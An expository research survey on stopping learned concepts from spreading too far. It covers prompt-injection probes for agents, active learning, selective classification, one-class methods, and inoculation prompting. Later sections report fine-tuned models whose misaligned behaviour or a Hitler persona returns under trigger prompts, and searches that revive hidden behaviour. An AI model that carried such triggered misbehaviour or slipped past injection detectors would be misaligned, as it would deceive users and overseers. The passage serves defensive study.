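In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) applied the idea to AI agents that read emails, files and web pages for a user. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the text an agent has just read contains a prompt injection. Suspicious texts go to a slower second check.

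Training data for such probes usually take positives from moments when the agent has just read an injection, and negatives from other moments in the same conversations. The attacks therefore come at typical points in the conversation and make the text longer. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers that describe only position in the conversation and text lengths. It reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, close to the 0.97 to 1.00 of real probes.

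They then added two kinds of near-miss negatives. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A harmless look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains an innocent notice. They also added the rest of the clean conversations and, as extra positives, versions of the attacks without formatting. The table compares the same type of classifier with and without these additions, using the median across six language models.

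| Share flagged as attacks | Familiar applications, usual data | Familiar applications, with additions | New applications, usual data | New applications, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks without formatting | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |
| Attacks that had fooled the agent | 91% | 95% | 69% | 82% |

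The last row uses a stricter cut-off than the others, one that flags only 1% of normal texts in the training applications.

Each kind of negative example mostly reduced false alarms on examples of the same kind. In familiar applications, using only clean twins cut the false alarm rate on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Using only look-alikes cut the rate on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of twins. Clean moments from other points in the conversations were much less useful than the twins, even in equal numbers.

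For each model in the familiar applications, Kale and Vishwanath added only 111 to 139 distinct twins and about 500 look-alikes to more than 12,000 ordinary negatives. But a developer can only make a twin by running the same task again without the attack, which is easy in a simulation and harder with real users.

The tighter boundary also lowered recall somewhat. In new applications, the improved probe gave lower scores overall and flagged only 58% of attacks without formatting. When Kale and Vishwanath set the cut-off using the new application's traffic, the improved probe caught 74% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while a standard probe with a different fitting procedure caught 87%.

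A common objection to adding negatives is that they cannot cover neighbours nobody thought of. Yudkowsky illustrated this with poisoned burritos, where excluding one toxin leaves the others. Kale and Vishwanath's experiment supports a milder version of the objection. Their training look-alikes all used one attack format, so they also tested harmless notices in two other formats. Adding the negatives cut false alarms on these from 92% to 49% in familiar applications. The negatives therefore helped with neighbours that resembled them, but only partly. To guard against neighbours nobody anticipated, a learner has to treat unfamiliar cases differently from familiar ones.

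### Asking about doubtful cases

One way to limit the spread is active learning, in which the learner selects doubtful cases for labeling. A case is doubtful if some hypotheses that fit the examples include it in the concept and others exclude it.

Mansouri and colleagues calculate how many questions a learner needs to ask when an expert can recognise members but never confirms that a case is not one. The learner picks a case from the unlabeled data. If it is a member, the expert says so with probability ω. If the expert gives no answer, the case may be a non-member or a member the expert failed to recognise. Suppose an informant recognises half of all couriers, and a person who travels and phones like a courier has a one-in-three chance of being one. If the informant does not recognise this person, the chance falls only to one in five, and asking the same informant again will not lower it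 further.

If the learner is given the class prior π, it first discards every hypothesis that accepts noticeably more than a share π of the population. It then queries cases on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. Each confirmed member eliminates the hypotheses that reject it, and the learner stops when the remaining hypotheses disagree on at most a share ε of the population. Limiting how much of the population a hypothesis can accept makes up for the missing negative answers, because it keeps false positives from outnumbering missed members.

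The number of questions is at most on the order of

(θ²/ω) · ln(1/ε) · (d ln θ + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))

where d is the VC dimension and θ, the disagreement coefficient, measures how widely similar hypotheses can disagree. If each hypothesis in a group differs from a central one on at most a share r of the population, the group as a whole disagrees on at most θr. For rules that accept every temperature below some limit, θ is 2, because the limits can lie only a share r to either side of the central one. For half-planes and a population spread evenly around a circle, θ is infinite. Each half-plane may exclude only a tiny arc, but the arcs can be anywhere. The formula then gives no guarantee.

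Reducing the error from 10% to 0.1% takes about 100 times as many randomly drawn positives, but only about three times as many questions when θ is small.

If the learner does not know π, the guarantee includes another term that grows with 1/π², which is a million for the couriers. The learner first has to estimate how often the expert recognises members, and random questions rarely reach a member. The proofs also assume that one of the hypotheses is correct and that the expert is equally likely to recognise each member. An informant who knew only the couriers at official crossings would violate the second assumption.

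A learner may also need to query a person after training, when it encounters an unfamiliar case. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of house cats and dogs. The pictures don't determine whether wild cats count as cats, so ideally the classifier would flag them as ambiguous. MIRI called the problem of detecting such cases inductive ambiguity identification.

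The KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework treats the problem as a game. In each round, the learner receives a new case and outputs either the probability that the case belongs to the concept or "I don't know". If a probability is off by more than a set tolerance, the learner loses. If it answers "I don't know", it receives a label for the case. The learner keeps the models that have predicted well and gives a probability only when their predictions nearly agree. According to MIRI, it can win with high probability, without answering "I don't know" too often, if the true model is among those it considers and those models are few or form a simple linear family with few dimensions.

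Even a finite set of hypotheses can require too many questions. If the labels contain no errors, every question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so n hypotheses require at most n − 1 questions. But with the earlier rules on thirty yes-or-no features, each of which accepts every description except one, the learner might have to ask about more than a billion descriptions. Every new description is doubtful because one rule rejects it, and a "yes" eliminates only that rule.

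Queries about the edge of one concept may also fail to reveal another concept that fits the examples. In an old and possibly untrue story, a network that seemed to recognise tanks had really learned to recognise sunny days, because every photograph of a tank was taken in good weather. Suppose the network could request labels for images of medium brightness. It might generate meaningless patterns, have them all labelled "not a tank", and learn that tanks appear only in very bright images. An image of a tank on a cloudy day would be a more useful query, but to choose it, the learner must already have identified "tank" and "sunny day" as concepts that both fit the examples. DivDis, a method that trains heads to disagree, is one way to find such alternatives.

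### Leaving the rest to a person

A learner can also decline to answer some cases, which researchers call selective classification. In the most cautious form, the learner accepts a case if every hypothesis consistent with the examples accepts it, rejects the case if none does, and refers the rest to a person. If the true concept is among the hypotheses the learner considers, every answer the learner gives is right.

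This deals with neighbours that nobody listed, as long as the learner's features distinguish them. Suppose the agency's data show who holds a press card, and none of the 100 known couriers does. A learner that assumes a range for each feature will then never accept a cardholder on its own, even if nobody at the agency has thought about journalists.

But with only positive examples, the learner can't reject anyone either, because a rule that accepts the whole country also fits them, so it would refer almost every phone user. It could reject some people if it had negative examples or knew π. If the country has 1,000 couriers, the learner can discard any rule that accepts many more. A rule whose ranges include cardholders accepts nearly 3,000 people, so the learner can reject the journalists instead of referring them.

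Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed this kind of learner in 2010, for data with both positive and negative labels. If there are N hypotheses and m random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner refers at most this share of the population:

(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

In the proof, the hypotheses that survive training agree on the label of every example, so no example can lie in the region where they disagree. If that region holds a share u of the population, the probability that none of the m examples falls in it is (1 − u)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−um). There are 2ᴺ possible sets of surviving hypotheses, so the probability that any set with a region at least that large survives is at most 2ᴺe^(−um). Setting this bound equal to δ gives the formula.

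For 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the learner refers at most 7.2% of cases. With a million hypotheses, it would need nearly ten million examples for the same guarantee. With infinitely many hypotheses, there may be no guarantee, even if the VC dimension is small. In the example of the million points on a circle, a half-plane can exclude any single point, so after 100 positive examples the learner must refer the other 999,900.

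The region it refers also tends to grow with the number of features. Suppose members fill a box and their k measurements are independent. On each measurement, the range of n random examples covers a share (n − 1)/(n + 1) of members on average. A new member must fall within every range to be in the closure, which happens with probability

((n − 1)/(n + 1))ᵏ

With 100 examples, the learner accepts 96% of members if there are two measurements, 82% if there are ten and 14% if there are 100 measurements. With 300 measurements, it accepts 0.2% and refers nearly everyone else. Straight-line rules are even worse, because if all the features are yes-or-no, such a rule can separate any one description from all the others. The closure of the positive examples then contains only descriptions the learner has already seen.

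Developers often refer only the cases on which a trained classifier is unsure. This keeps the number of referrals manageable, but a classifier can be confident about cases unlike anything in its training data. The three-input network described earlier eventually gives everyone in the country a probability of nearly 100%, so it would refer nobody.

### Penalising size

If referring everything unfamiliar takes too much work, the developer can instead build a preference for small concepts into training. For example, one-class methods fit the smallest region that holds most of the positive examples.

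David Tax and Robert Duin's method from 2004 fits a sphere. It chooses the centre and the radius R that minimise

R² + C · (total overshoot)

where an example's overshoot is how far its squared distance from the centre exceeds R². A large C keeps nearly every example inside, while a smaller C lets the sphere shrink and leave some out. Measuring distance with a suitable similarity function lets the boundary bend around clusters. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues published a closely related method in 2001, in which the developer sets ν, the largest share of the examples that may lie outside the boundary.

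Leaving out some examples protects against scattered mistakes in the list, but it can also remove real members of a kind that the list under-represents. The police caught couriers mostly at official crossings, so only ten of the 100 known couriers used back roads, although 80% of all couriers did. With ν at 10%, the method could treat all ten as outliers and exclude back-road couriers.

The guarantee covers only the examples that stay inside the region and does not limit the number of non-members there. The smallest region also depends on how the developer measures size. If the agency records travel time in minutes instead of hours, differences in travel time count 60 times as much. Blanchard and colleagues showed that a small volume is the right aim only if non-members are spread evenly over the members' region.

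A similar proposal aims to make classifiers answer "unknown" to anything unfamiliar. Besides errors, it penalises the complexity of the rule and the share of all possible inputs that the classifier accepts. The two added penalties favour a simple, tight boundary, like Yudkowsky's conservative concepts. The share is easy to calculate for a decision tree. For example, a tree that accepts 50 of 256 possible brightness levels accepts about 20% of inputs.

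The share is much less useful for photographs. Almost every possible combination of pixels looks like static, so a rule that accepts only cats and a rule that accepts every animal both accept almost none of them. The proposal suggests measuring the share in a compressed representation of the images instead, but includes no experiments. Running both rules on unlabeled photographs would show how many more real images the broader rule accepts. A penalty on volume also discourages a classifier from accepting kinds of image that nobody has collected, which this test would miss.

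### Tying a behaviour to a prompt

Developers who fine-tune a language model cannot list every rule that fits its training answers, so they need other ways to limit the spread. Training only the later layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice but not of sycophancy. Developers can also keep the answers and change the instructions that come before them.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) limited the spread by training with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removing the prompt. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. Models trained on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" showed far less broad misalignment, although they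 still wrote insecure code.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising. If the model gives an answer a probability of 1% without the prompt and 50% with it, the prompt reduces the penalty, −ln p, from 4.6 to 0.7. Training then puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. Their comparisons support this explanation. Prompts that described the behaviour worked, but a similar prompt without the description did not.

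A prompt can fail to limit the spread if it does not bring out the behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to elicit bad advice before fine-tuning, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

Inoculation also creates a new boundary. The training data contain only positive examples of the prompts under which the model should misbehave, so nothing in them marks where that set ends. Dubiński and colleagues found that this boundary can spread far. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, and then asked for its name in the format those 90 answers used. When trained without inoculation, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time.

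They then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation succeeded in seven of them, which said "Hitler" at most 1% of the time with no system prompt but nearly always with the training prompt. The persona also returned under prompts that resembled the training prompt, including one with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied greatly between training runs, and the persona spread much less with a different inoculation prompt.

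### Negatives for prompts

Developers can limit the spread by supplying negative examples of prompts. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, call their version stratified inoculation. They studied data in which most answers combined a trait the developer wants, such as technical financial language, with one the developer doesn't want, such as reckless recommendations. Only 5% of the answers had the wanted trait alone.

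Plain inoculation puts the same prompt before every answer, while the stratified method puts it only before the mixed answers. The stratified method also repeats the clean answers until they fill a quarter of the training data, and gives them varied prompts that do not ask for the bad behaviour. Some are neutral or irrelevant, such as a remark about how long honey keeps. Others ask for the opposite behaviour, or quote the inoculation prompt and tell the model not to follow it, which makes them near-miss negatives.

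The table shows results for three kinds of harmful advice. The first two columns of figures give the average strength of the unwanted advice, from 0 to 100, when the prompt did not ask for it. The other columns give the share of misaligned answers to general questions.

| Topic of training | Unwanted advice, plain | Unwanted advice, stratified | Misaligned, no inoculation | Misaligned, plain | Misaligned, stratified |
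|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 79.1 | 28.6 | 76.0% | 28.5% | 12.6% |
| Extreme sports | 62.5 | 31.6 | 33.9% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Medicine | 72.9 | 29.7 | 59.9% | 29.3% | 10.6% |

For extreme sports, the stratified method did about as well as training entirely on clean answers, which scored 30.1 for unwanted advice. For finance, it still did much worse than clean answers, which scored 3.9. The misalignment rates for finance are less certain than the others because fewer than 40% of the stratified models' answers were coherent enough to count.

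Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested six pairs of traits. The stratified method reduced the unwanted trait in all six pairs and kept more of the wanted trait in five of them. In the finance pair, the score for technical language fell from 87.9 to 80.1.

These negative examples also gave some protection under kinds of prompt that the training had not included, but the protection was weakest for prompts close to the original wording. In all three harmful-advice tests, the unwanted behaviour was strongest under prompts with the same form as the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice" when training had used "You give reckless financial advice".

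The unwanted behaviour spread substantially more when the researchers put mixed answers among the clean ones, but putting clean answers among the mixed ones made little difference. A developer who is unsure about an answer should therefore leave it out of the clean set. However, the researchers misplaced answers at random, and a real filter might miss the same subtle kind of bad answer every time.

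Stratified inoculation narrows the set of prompts that trigger the behaviour, but anyone who types the training prompt can still bring it back. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) uses a new artificial word as the prompt instead of an English sentence. The developer teaches the model the word's meaning before fine-tuning and removes the word before release, so users cannot type it.

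On the main tests, typing the English description of the behaviour produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after stratified inoculation and at most 8% of the time after the new method. One of the three models also lost part of the wanted trait. The method failed to contain sycophancy and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that it hides the behaviour without deleting it. In two of the three models, an automated search with access to the weights found prompts that brought some of the behaviour back.
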